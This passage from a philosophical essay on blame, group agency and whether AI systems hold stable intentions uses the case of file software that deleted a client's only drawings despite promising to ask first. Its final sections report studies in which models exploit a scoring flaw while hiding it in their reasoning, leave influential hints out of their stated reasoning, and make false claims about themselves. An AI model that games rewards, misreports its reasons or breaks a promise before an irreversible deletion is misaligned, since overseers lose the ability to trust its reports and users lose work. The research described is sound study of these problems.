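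According to McGeer, most philosophers think of capacities as being like fragility. A glass is fragile because of how it is made, whether or not anyone drops it, and changing this takes work. She follows Gilbert Ryle in thinking that responding to reasons is more like mountaineering or speaking a language. Such skills come in degrees, develop through practice and feedback, and decay without them, as people find when they try to speak a language they last used in childhood. Some skills need feedback from other people. A climber can learn some things from the rock, but nobody can learn alone how to live by norms that people work out together and keep revising.

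Blame is part of this feedback. When the owner blames the employee, she also calls for a reply. The employee may see that the owner had reason to ask, feel sorry and resolve to do better. If the owner sees this and forgives her, the employee will be more confident of doing better. Or the employee may be indignant, because the owner had told her that morning to stop asking so many questions. Then they have to work out whether one or both of them missed something. In either case, at least one of them can become better at noticing the reasons that matter in such cases. McGeer thinks adults need this as well as children, since an adult's sensitivity to reasons can also improve or decline.

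A responsible agent therefore needs less than the capacities-first view requires. It only has to be susceptible to the influence of blame that it experiences as a moral demand, even if it could not have responded to the relevant reasons when it acted. The dog on the sofa may not meet this condition, since it perhaps responds to scolding only as it would to tin foil.

The account looks circular, because blame is apt only if its target has a certain capacity, but the target is supposed to get that capacity from being blamed. McGeer replies that the capacity blame requires is not quite the same as the one it produces. A baby can't speak, but unlike a teddy bear, it can learn to from people who talk to it as though it understood. Likewise, the six-year-old who deleted the files may have little grasp of what a promise requires, but if he can feel the force of "You said you would ask", he is already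 susceptible to blame in the way it requires. This removes the circle as long as we can identify that susceptibility without already knowing who is responsible. McGeer leaves most of the task of identifying it to psychology, though she suspects that ordinary human emotions play a large part in it.

Bagley's *Properly Proleptic Blame* raises a related puzzle. If the offender could come to accept the critic's demand by reasoning soundly from what she already cares about, she has only made a mistake in her reasoning, and hostility seems unnecessary. If she could not, addressing her is futile. Bagley answers that an offender's reasons may be indeterminate, and that blame is a proleptic response to this. For example, an employee might care about the owner's work and also about being left to get on with things, and it may not be settled which should give way. This account fits many quarrels between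 friends and colleagues, where people find out what they care about partly by having to answer for it, but it fits less well where the offender's priorities are clear and bad.

An even older objection is that blame can be useful without being deserved. Strawson's pessimist tells the optimist that the effectiveness of blame is not even the right sort of basis for it. If a manager publicly blames an innocent employee for the lost drawings, the whole office may become more careful, but she has still wronged him. McGeer's theory would not justify blaming him, because he missed no reason that the blame could help him see. But the theory still needs to explain why someone who did miss a reason *deserves* blame and does not merely stand to benefit from it.

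McGeer first argues that her rivals do no better. On the capacities-first view, an employee deserves blame only if she was able to respond to her reasons and failed to. If she failed because some chance factor got in the way, as when a fragile glass happens to survive a fall, the failure was hardly her doing. If she failed because she was too lazy to think, we can ask whether she was able to overcome her laziness. If she wasn't, we are blaming her for something she could not help. If she was, we still have to explain why she didn't overcome it. McGeer sees no way out except a mysterious power to choose that nothing explains.

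Her rivals can reply that not every explanation of a failure excuses it. If the employee failed to ask because she cared more about leaving early than about the owner's drawings, her priorities explain the deletion, and they are also what the owner resents. The failure seems to be hers because it came from what she cared about, not from an accident. If so, desert depends at least partly on the attitudes her action expressed, not only on whether she had the capacity to do better.

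McGeer thinks that people who say "You could have done otherwise" are seldom reporting an abstract possibility. They are telling someone that she has the ability to do better and urging her to do so. In McGeer's view, the right question about desert is whether people with this developing skill deserve the feedback they need to maintain it. She answers that they do, and that withholding it would fail to respect them as persons.

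This view has some merit. If colleagues decide that a man is hopeless and so never complain about his broken promises, they do treat him with a kind of contempt. But deserving feedback is different from deserving resentment. A student who hands in a careless essay deserves comments on it, whether or not anyone has a right to be angry with her. McGeer accepts part of this consequence, since she thinks her view undermines purely retributive blame and punishment. Someone who believes a cruel man deserves to suffer for what he did will find her notion of desert too mild.

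The dead are also a difficulty, because blame can no longer teach them anything. McGeer replies that blame can serve other functions, such as signalling to others that the dead person was able to respond to reasons and that the speaker stands by the norms that person broke. This explains why people go on blaming the dead, but it doesn't show that the dead deserve it in her sense, because they can't use feedback. McGeer still counts living people who stubbornly resist all criticism as proper targets, unless there is good evidence of a psychological disorder, because she requires only that they be able to respond.

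### What each kind of criticism requires

The three views agree that assessment needs a standard that the target's conduct can meet or miss, and that a critic who complains that something failed to act on an intention must be entitled to attribute that intention to it. Even some moral judgments can be assessments of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. J. C. Smart and Gary Watson both describe a kind of blame that works like grading and can be quite dispassionate. But grading in Smart's sense already implies that the person is morally responsible, so it requires more of its target than calling a chess move a blunder does.

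They differ over answerability and accountability. In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) explains that answering for an action, in the relevant sense, means giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. Even an accurate printout of the causes of a deletion would not do this.

| | Capacities come first | Treatment partly makes the agent | Blame can run ahead of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
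| Assessment | A standard that applies to the conduct | An interpretation that works, and a standard | A standard that applies to the conduct |
| Answerability | The ability to judge one's own reasons and act on them | The ability to reciprocate, to give one's reasons from a privileged position and to change in response to argument | Enough understanding of the question to learn from having to answer it |
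| Accountability | A choice of value, with the ability to judge it and control over it | Awareness of what one was doing, and a near enough approach to the ideal of a person | Susceptibility to blame as a moral demand |

The engineer's argument therefore fails for assessment on all three views, because we can assess the software without presupposing that any norm binds it. For answerability and accountability, the argument works only if a "true agent" must be able to do more than pursue goals, and Dennett requires nearly as much of such an agent as Pettit does. McGeer rejects the second premise if it means that the target must have been able to see and act on its moral reasons when it acted. But she doesn't think that a practice of blaming is enough, and she would not hold the rats of Autun responsible.

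None of these views makes the file software answerable or accountable merely because its owner can predict it by attributing intentions to it. The hardest cases for the engineer are those like the six-year-old, who could not yet judge well what he was doing but could learn to do so from someone who took his promise seriously. Pettit would say that the boy's mother has a good reason to treat him as responsible even though he is not yet fit to be held responsible. On McGeer's view, the boy is already responsible to some degree because he can learn in this way.

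## What do companies and other organised groups show?

The records company that deleted the drawings broke its promise, although neither of the employees involved broke a promise of their own. People complain about companies, courts and governments in this way every day, but many would hesitate to say that a company really intends anything. Organised groups are the best-studied example of things that we hold to their stated beliefs and intentions while doubting that they are agents.

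Such complaints may only be shorthand for complaints about people. The philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, thinks Quinton may be right about the working class, which is too loosely connected to act as a single agent. But a court or a board has rules for reaching decisions, and a puzzle about voting shows that those decisions can differ from what most of its members think.

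### Three judges and a contract

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and he did it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Did the contract forbid the action? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
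| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) calls the general version the discursive dilemma and argues that it will arise for any group that avows purposes.

The court could vote only on liability. It would then find for the defendant but could not explain why, since each point against him has majority support. Or it could vote on the premises and derive the verdict from them, in which case it would find him liable although two of the three judges think he is not.

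A group that must answer for its past judgements cannot avoid taking a position on the premises of a new decision if it has already announced one. Suppose the records company has a board of three directors. In January, two of them vote that clients' drawings are irreplaceable. In March, one of those two and the third director vote that the company must always ask before deleting anything irreplaceable. In June, a client asks whether the company has to ask before deleting his drawings, and only the director who voted for both decisions thinks it does. If the board follows the majority, it contradicts its earlier decisions. If it tells the client yes, it overrules two of its three members. If it withdraws one of its earlier decisions, it goes against the majority that still supports it. So the board can be consistent only by departing from majority opinion on at least one of the three questions.

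List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. As Pauer-Studer explains in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, they showed that no method of combining members' views on connected questions can do all of the following:

- work for every combination of consistent individual views;
- always give the group a complete and consistent set of views;
- give every member equal weight;
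- settle each question in the same way, by looking only at what members think about that question.

List and Pettit think groups do best to relax the last condition. A board might, for example, take questions in order and let its earlier answers settle later ones. But this would commit it to its early mistakes, and whoever set the order could manipulate the result. Townsend (2013) reports in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that Pettit favours a "straw vote". Members vote provisionally, compare the result with the group's other judgements and, if they find a conflict, vote on which judgement to give up.

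List's version of the court case adds a third premise, that the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore has a majority, and a court that reasons from its premises will find the defendant liable even though all three judges think he is not. (This cannot happen with two premises and three judges, because if both premises have majorities, at least one judge must accept both.) The court's verdict can't be shorthand for what its members believe, because none of them believes it.

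### Are group agents real?

A critic could accept all of this and still say that the court's "belief" is only a line in its records. List answers with an argument from the social sciences:

1. Social scientists cannot explain what certain groups do without treating them as intentional agents.
2. If scientists cannot explain a thing's behaviour without crediting it with some property, we have good, though defeasible, grounds for thinking that it really has that property.
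3. So we have such grounds for thinking that these groups really are intentional agents.

List compares this with the way we come to believe in physical forces. His main examples are economic theories in which firms maximise expected profit given their beliefs about the market, and Cold War models in which the United States and the Soviet Union each had goals and beliefs about what the other would do.

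He admits that these explanations are somewhat simplistic, but the perfectly rational firm may be a simplified version of a real, less rational agent, just as a frictionless plane is a simplified version of a real plane. This is a possible reply to a critic who points out that physicists also find it hard to do without frictionless planes, which do not exist. A better objection is that we can sometimes do without the group agent. If a family firm buys a football club because its owner loves football, his wishes explain the purchase and the firm's wishes add nothing. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects the general view that social theory can do without group agents. But List's first premise has to be tested group by group, and it is most plausible where no individual's wishes match what the group does.

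The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen reaches a similar conclusion through interpretivism. In a passage quoted in Szigeti's *Why Change the Subject?* (2014), she argues from cases like that of the three judges that groups themselves, and not only their members, are subject to norms of rationality. This makes it intelligible to attribute beliefs and intentions to groups, and suggests to her that groups are "literally intentional agents". An interpretivist does not have to treat the success of such attributions as evidence of some further fact.

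List and Tollefsen could therefore disagree about the records company, just as a realist and an interpretivist could disagree about the file software. If the company kept the account manager's email only in her outbox, and neither the client's file nor the procedure for full drives mentioned asking first, a realist may conclude that the company promised to ask but never intended to.

### A company that one can talk to

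The company would still have promised, however, and Pettit's case for corporate responsibility depends more on promising than on prediction. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. Only the first resembles what Dennett looks for in a chess program. The others concern how people come to speak for a group and how the group becomes bound by what they say.

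On Pettit's view, a company is "conversable", meaning that outsiders can ask what it thinks, remind it of what it said last year and object if the two conflict. It can't reply that a different majority was speaking last year, because nobody would deal with a company that disowned its statements so easily. Its members therefore have to keep its statements consistent with one another and with its conduct, even when this means overruling themselves.

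This is why Pettit does not think it is enough for members to appoint a spokesperson and go along with whatever she says, as in the theory he traces to Thomas Hobbes. If one director decides everything a company says, we can describe the company's views completely by describing hers. Pettit calls belief in such group agents a redundant realism.

In the file case, the account manager's reply commits the company because she has the authority to speak for it. The technician's ignorance may excuse him, but not the company, which could have made sure that he knew. If a visiting electrician had written the same sentence from the manager's computer, the company would have promised nothing. Whether a statement binds the company therefore depends partly on the company's internal rules about who speaks for it, and partly on what outsiders may reasonably take those rules to be.

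Pettit's conditions of value relevance, judgment and control differ somewhat from being open to conversation. List argues that companies can meet conditions much like these. They can have procedures for judging whether a plan is wrong and for acting on the answer, and they can collect information about the consequences at least as well as a single person. They can also have real alternatives, as when a board considers a safer plan and dismisses it. How many companies have such procedures is an empirical question, and List says only that it depends on how they are organised.

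### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, for Dover with its bow doors open, and capsized. Almost two hundred people died. According to List, who takes the story from Pettit, an official inquiry found that Townsend Thoresen, the company that ran the ferry, was sloppy "from top to bottom", with careless working and poor safety standards. Yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The courts could give no weight to the organisation's sloppiness because the law first required a liable individual.

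List denies that a company must have been responsible just because nobody else was responsible enough. Perhaps, unfortunately, people are sometimes harmed without anyone being fully responsible. If a crowd of pedestrians forms unforeseeably and people are hurt in a stampede, and neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, we do not look for a culprit. To distinguish the ferry from the stampede, one has to show that the company was itself fit to be held responsible.

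List also argues that we cannot always divide a group's responsibility among its members. Suppose a board of nine approves a reckless plan by seven votes to two. Each of the seven can truthfully say that the plan would have passed without his vote. By a subtler test, each is still responsible, because his vote belongs to some set of five that was just enough to pass the plan. But if responsibility depends on supporting the outcome, no judge in the three-premise court is responsible for the verdict, since every judge thought the defendant was not liable. To hold the judges responsible, one would have to look instead at their votes on the premises. Individuals may still be responsible for knowingly carrying out the group's decisions, authorising them or designing the organisation, but List argues that these shares of responsibility need not add up to the group's.

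The inquiry's finding creates a difficulty for List, however. A company in which nobody passes on warnings or checks what others have done may lack the procedures that would make it fit to be held responsible. If so, the more disorganised a company is, the less we can blame it. In response, List proposes that the law should require groups to show that they have such procedures before they operate in high-stakes settings, much as universities have to earn accreditation. If the ferry company could not have shown this, it should never have had permission to run ferries. The proposal would help to prevent future gaps in responsibility, but it leaves open how much blame the company deserved in 1987.

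### Whose inconsistency is it?

The case for group agents relies heavily on the idea that a court with inconsistent majorities is irrational. Townsend asks why we should think so. In his example, a television station asks three viewers whether to replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* with Olympic diving. Two of them want the diving, two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. The majority views conflict, but no viewer is confused, because each majority is a different pair. Calling the court irrational but the viewers merely divided seems to assume that the court is already a single agent.

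Pettit can answer that the judges, unlike the viewers, share a purpose. Each judge intends that together they uphold the law, partly because the others intend it too, and knows that they are all aware of this. This doesn't require a group agent, but it gives each judge a reason to want consistent rulings, because the court cannot both award damages and refuse them.

Townsend accepts this answer but thinks Pettit cannot explain how the judges then turn themselves into a group agent by setting up a way of reasoning as a group. He objects that when a judge reasons for the group, she acts as part of its machinery and not as an agent in her own right, and that people cannot intend to take part in that way. He compares this to the case of someone who hopes to discover by accident that his partner is having an affair. Such a person can wish for this but cannot intend it, because anything he did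 to bring it about would stop it from being an accident.

The comparison is unconvincing. A judge who agrees to derive verdicts from majority votes on the premises can foresee that she will sometimes have to announce a verdict she thinks is mistaken, and she can intend to do so. Similarly, referees knowingly agree to enforce rules they dislike. But Townsend's question about the television viewers still shows that inconsistent votes alone do not reveal a group agent. There must already be a reason to treat the votes as one body's judgements.

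Townsend tentatively suggests that recognition by other people helps do this. Clients who treat the records company's statements as binding give its staff a reason to develop procedures for living up to them. As with the scarecrow, though, recognition isn't enough, because someone in the group must also be able to respond to it.

Pauer-Studer argues that List and Pettit's account leaves out the group's own commitment to norms. In her view, they begin with a purely functional account of agency, on which an agent needs only representations, motivations and a way of turning them into action, and later add the ability to reflect on reasons without explaining how the two fit together. We can judge a program that turns a robot's inputs into movements mainly by its efficiency, but a court has to choose its procedure in light of what a court is for. If it owes the parties a reasoned judgment, for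 instance, it has a reason to vote on each premise, whereas a club choosing a restaurant might sensibly vote only on the result.

So, in Pauer-Studer's view, a group's principles and values must be part of what makes it an agent. This explains the complaint against the records company better than the functional account does. If looking after clients' records is part of what the company is, then deleting the only copy of a client's drawings is a failure by its own standards, even if its procedure for full drives allows it. But stating a principle in a founding document does not ensure that anyone acts on it. For example, a company could describe itself as a guardian of records and have no way of noticing when it destroys them.

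### Can a group be irrational without reasoning?

András Szigeti accepts that groups can have beliefs that none of their members has, and that a group can be irrational when every member is rational. But he denies that this makes groups responsible for their irrationality. Irrational people can notice conflicts among their beliefs and do something about them, which is what Szigeti means by reasoning. Thermostats and pigeons may conform to norms of rationality, but they do not reason in this sense, and he thinks groups don't either.

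Szigeti says that a committee contradicts itself because its members failed to think about how their views would combine. They are only sometimes to blame for this. He also holds that any reason for the group to do something is already a reason for one or more individuals, though it may concern the group rather than the individuals' own affairs. On this view, the owner can call the records company inconsistent, but she can demand an explanation only from someone who works there.

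List has a partial reply. A person's actions belong to her and not to her cerebellum (a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement), and would even if some smaller agent were doing the cerebellum's job. So a company's actions do not belong to the people who do its work just because they do it. But this analogy is about who acts, so it does not answer Szigeti's question about who reasons. He can still say that when the owner's letter arrives, only people will read it and think about it.

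Even so, these people will not be thinking only about what they themselves did. A manager who joined after the deletion never promised the owner anything, yet she has a reason to apologise and to offer compensation from the company's funds, because the company made a promise. Szigeti can call this a reason for an individual that concerns the group, but explaining why she has it requires mentioning a commitment that is not hers and may not belong to anyone still on the staff. Szigeti's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that groups do their own thinking than against the claim that they have commitments of their own.

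### Rallies, rescuers and hedge funds

Both sides in this dispute tend to assume that a group is either a fully responsible agent or not responsible at all. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, argues that groups can be responsible in some ways and not in others. He adapts Shoemaker's division between attributability, accountability and answerability, and matches each kind of responsibility to a kind of group:

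- A neo-Nazi rally may have no spokesperson and no way of making decisions, but it expresses a shared outlook. People can disdain it for that outlook, which is a matter of attributability.
- Strangers who join together to save a child in a runaway hot-air balloon may have no values in common. But they understand that the child depends on them and can work together to help. Gratitude towards them is a matter of accountability, which for Shoemaker concerns regard for others.
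- A hedge fund that invests in weapons and child labour can deliberate and decide, but may be unable to recognise moral reasons. People can disapprove of its judgment, which is a matter of answerability in Shoemaker's sense.

Knudsen needs each of these capacities to belong to the group and not just to its members. He argues that a capacity belongs to the group if the members influence one another so that they behave differently together than they would apart. This condition is easy to meet, since friends who laugh more at a film because they are watching it together would also meet it. We might also disdain the rally simply because we disdain what each marcher is there to support.

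The hedge fund is a more persuasive example, and it challenges Pettit's view. A fund can be easy to talk to, keep every contract and correct any inconsistency in its reports, yet treat the harm it does only as a cost. Its clients could hold it to its word, but moral reproach would affect it only as a threat to its profits. A group that can keep its commitments may therefore still be unable to understand what is wrong with a commitment it should never have made.

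### Things without human members

Some of this also applies to non-human systems that are not groups. The court in which no judge believes the verdict shows that a system can have a position that none of its parts has. We therefore cannot conclude that a system has no beliefs or intentions merely because no single component has them. The discursive dilemma also suggests that any system whose statements come from several separate processes may contradict itself even when each process works well. To stay consistent, the system needs a way to compare new statements with old ones and decide which to give up.

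Conclusions about consciousness are harder to draw. List argues that groups can be responsible even though they are almost certainly not conscious, since they lack the dense internal feedback found in the human cortex. If he is right, an agent can be responsible without itself having experiences. But every group he considers is made up of conscious people, so these cases cannot show whether something containing no conscious beings could be responsible.

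The human members are also most of the reason it is worth criticising a group. If the owner writes to the records company, someone there can understand that the drawings mattered to her, feel ashamed and persuade colleagues to change the procedure. If a court fines the company, people who care about its money or reputation will want to know what went wrong. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that neither groups nor robots are fit to be held responsible, but someone who disagrees with them about groups could still agree about robots. List says there is no conceptual reason why a robot could not meet his conditions, and he may be right, but the robot would have to meet them without human members who already understand what a promise is.

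If everyone at the records company left while its computers went on sending invoices and clearing full drives, the company would still have its name, bank account and standing procedures, and a court could order payment from the account. The owner could still truthfully say that the company had broken its promise, but nobody would be there to read her letter or explain why the promise was broken.

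## Do current AI systems have beliefs and intentions stable enough to be held to?

The file software has no staff who could read the owner's letter and remember what someone had told her, so an intention to ask before deleting could have been abandoned only if the software itself had that intention. The owner knows for certain only that the language model generated the promise to ask and later issued the delete commands. She concludes that the software abandoned its intention, but the firm's engineer can conclude from the same two facts that it never had one.

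### A broken intention or a false attribution

The facts fit at least three explanations. The software may have intended all night to ask, but failed to. It may have formed the intention and lost it during several hours of sorting files, much as the employee might forget a promise. Or the model may have generated the sentence only because such text usually follows a request to clear a drive, and the software was never disposed to ask. In that case, the mismatch shows only that the owner was wrong about the software. She can complain that the sentence misled her, but not that the software failed to do what it intended.

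In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) counts a mental state as the cause of an action only if the person would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in other, similar circumstances. For example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes his arm to go up because the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would have gone up with it even if the meeting had been slightly different.

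An investigator could apply this to the software by restoring the drive, running the software a hundred times from the same starting point and counting how often it asks before deleting. She would then remove the promise from the model's context (the text it takes in) and run it a hundred more times. If it asks in 95 runs with the promise and 30 without it, the promise, or some state that came with it, makes a difference, and the loss of the drawings looks like a lapse. If it asks in 30 runs either way, the promise made no difference. If it asks in 95 either way, the software probably has a standing policy of asking that doesn't depend on having promised. She should also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the folders, because List's second condition concerns similar circumstances, not just identical ones. Nobody can rerun the employee's night, so the evidence about software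 could in principle be better than the evidence about a person.

Failures still need interpreting. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a common argument from failure, which they call the robustness strategy. For example, if a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor begins to suspect that she has memorised the answers. Critics of language models similarly argue that a model with some capacity would succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough. When the model fails at some of these tasks, they conclude that the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

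Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures are evidence, but note that a system's competence, meaning what it is able to do, can differ from its performance on a given occasion. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like failing to see the letters than failing to count them. People also make systematic mistakes without lacking the relevant ability. Many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer.

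So the engineer can't infer from one night's deletions that the software never intended to ask. Perhaps the promise had dropped out of the model's context by the time it reached the drawings. But this kind of excuse holds only if the software asks reliably on short jobs and stops asking on long ones. If its failures are scattered over jobs of every length, positing an intention that something keeps blocking explains nothing, and the owner should stop attributing that intention to the software.

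### What the models represent, and what they do

Whether a language model can have such an intention at all is disputed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the problem into whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations of the world. Their main example is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers trained programs called probes to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves. When the researchers excluded every game that opened with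 one particular move from the training data, the model played just as well in those games, which memorised sequences could not explain. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies in which changing a model's internal states changed its output, which suggests that the model uses the information in those states and that it isn't merely detectable by a probe.

Representing the board is not enough for having a belief about it. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The file software might represent the folder as holding the only copy of the drawings without being disposed to act on that. It is also unclear whether models track which of the things they represent are true. Some researchers claim to have found an internal marker of truth, but Levinstein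 and Daniel Herrmann argue that the studies behind this claim are flawed.

The evidence about action is more mixed. In 2024, Mei and colleagues had models play games in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals after playing the responder, and GPT-4 asked for less as a responder after playing the proposer. More recent coding agents (language models with tools for editing and running programs) often write out a plan, follow it over many steps and revise it when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file and intends to fix it.

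Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions. Each session starts afresh, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up. And training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all shape the agent's conduct at once, so its apparent goals may be a mix of competing tendencies. The first doesn't rule out criticism, since employees can be criticized even though most of them get their goals from their employers. The other two matter more, because a critic has little to appeal to when an intention lasts only until the next session or competing tendencies easily override it.

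They consider instability the most serious threat. A slight change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the system as pursuing any single goal. They suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. A session playing chess, for example, would want to win and have no interest in poetry, even if yesterday's session wrote some. The other is that the system has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its outputs vary because they do not always match what it believes.

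Both replies would preserve the attribution but limit or change the criticism. If every session is a new agent, the owner can hold the software only to what it intended within that session, so she cannot hold it on Tuesday to what it resolved on Monday. If the software's real goal is to please her, it may never have intended to ask, and the right criticism is that it was insincere. But losing her drawings did not please the owner, and a goal as loose as pleasing the user fits almost any output.

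### Where an intention would be kept

Older designs for artificial agents avoided much of this trouble. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) contrasts language-model agents with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores and consults them together whenever it acts. If the file software were a BDI agent, the engineer could check whether its store of intentions contained "ask before deleting" at three in the morning.

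A language model has no such store. Perrier (2025), in *Position*, says that agents built on language models inherit awkward properties from them. The models are stateless, so they carry nothing over from one call to the next except the text that someone feeds back in. They are also stochastic, so the same input can produce different outputs, and they are sensitive to wording. Perrier concludes that we cannot assume such an agent persists over time or acts consistently.

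Developers can make up for some of this by having the agent write down its goals and plans in ordinary language and read them back before each step. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of philosophical theories, such agents can have beliefs and desires, partly because their designers meant the written notes to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. It allows that theories that tie belief to the particular workings of the human mind may imply otherwise. A written note is also easier to inspect than a brain, but it counts as an intention only if it guides what the agent does. Similarly, a diary entry that says "go to the gym" doesn't by itself show that the writer intends to go.

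### Mindless machines, role-players and minimal agents

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) sorts the wider debate into three positions. According to the first, language models are mindless machines, and crediting them with mental states is both false and inappropriate. People often defend this position by saying that a model is "just" predicting the next word. Shevlin replies that almost any complex system has several correct descriptions. For example, we can describe how people sense temperature by what the sense is for, how the body compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or which nerves carry those signals, and none of these descriptions rules out the others. So a complete account of a model's arithmetic wouldn't show that it has no beliefs.

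He does think such arguments are partly right. Some mental concepts are "deep", in that they apply only to things with the right inner workings. Mental imagery is an example. People with aphantasia, who report little or no imagery, can still do well at tasks that others solve by picturing an object and rotating it, and we conclude that they manage without imagery rather than that they have an unusual kind. Nausea is also deep, so a chatbot that reports feeling sick is almost certainly not sick. Belief and desire are "shallow" by comparison, because we attribute them mainly based on stable patterns in what someone does.

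The second position treats a language model as playing a role. Shevlin takes the idea from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who recommended it as a way of using words like "believes" without being misled by them. It explains strange cases well. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a vending business in its offices, under the name Claudius. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and announced that it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". The announcement suited the part of a shopkeeper, but nothing in the system corresponded to a plan to put on a tie.

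If the file software was only playing the part of a careful assistant, the owner's complaint that it broke its intention is like a reader's complaint about Hamlet. But Shevlin finds this position unstable. We can predict what a character on stage will do because a real actor, with real intentions, is working out how the character would behave. If no such agent is behind the assistant, something else must explain why we can predict so much by treating it as one. The explanation could be the vast amount of human writing in its training data. Shevlin thinks this fits the earliest models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than current assistants, which keep a fairly constant personality while they search the web, take in new information and work with other systems.

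That leads him to the third position, that language models are minimal cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He proposes treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how much a state responds to evidence and how widely it is used in reasoning. Human beliefs also vary in these ways. For example, patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet they don't connect this idea with their other beliefs or ask where the real relative has gone.

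This seems a better way to frame the dispute than a single yes or no, but a state might do well on Shevlin's dimensions on average and still not be something a critic can hold a system to. An intention to ask before deleting, for example, has to last until the deletion and affect it. A model that reasons very well about file management but whose resolutions last only ten steps may have many beliefs but no intentions worth appealing to.

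Other philosophers reach firmer conclusions from a general theory. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that models sometimes invent a new name and use it to refer to a new thing, which a printing press cannot do. They argue that the easiest explanation is that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind. They count this as evidence because they take seriously interpretivism, the view that such explanations settle whether a system has these attitudes. Barandiaran (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, denies that language models are autonomous agents and calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". On his view, an agent must be the product of its own activity and generate its own norms or goals, and a language model meets neither condition. If he is right, a language model has no standards of its own that it could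 fail to meet.

List argues that we have reason to think an AI system is an agent if we cannot explain its behaviour otherwise, the same argument he uses for companies. He adds that explaining what an agent did means assuming that it had options and chose among them, so a system whose goals make a difference to what it does also has free will in a practical sense. He also notes that users want to know why a system did one thing and not another, which gives developers a good reason to build systems with stable goals that they can cite in answer. This isn't evidence that anyone has built such a system. List doesn't claim to settle whether any current system qualifies as an agent, and he endorses the view that whether AI systems have beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

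### Testing for coherence, follow-through and honest reasons

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences were consistent with one another. They drew pairs from a list of 500 possible outcomes, asked models which of each pair they preferred, and checked whether a single scale of values could account for the answers. Such a scale fitted better the more capable the model was. Davidson's tenant ranked three houses in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models did this with fewer than one in a hundred sets of three outcomes.

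But these were forced choices, so a system with no preference between two outcomes still had to name one. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed considerably with the format of the question, and that a model's position on some values poorly predicted its position on others. The two findings are compatible, because a model may rank outcomes consistently when the question keeps the same form and differently when the form changes. The second finding matters more to the critic, since real tasks don't come in a standard format.

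Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values models state with the actions they choose. They asked models how far they agreed with each of 56 values in settings that combined twelve countries with eleven social topics. The models then chose between two actions, one in keeping with the value and one against it, drawn from a set of about 14,800. The choices often failed to match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied with the model and the setting. But the models were only choosing between descriptions of actions, whereas the file software used tools to act. A model that picks "ask first" from a list may or may not ask when it is running a clean-up.

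The third line concerns reasons. Many recent models generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

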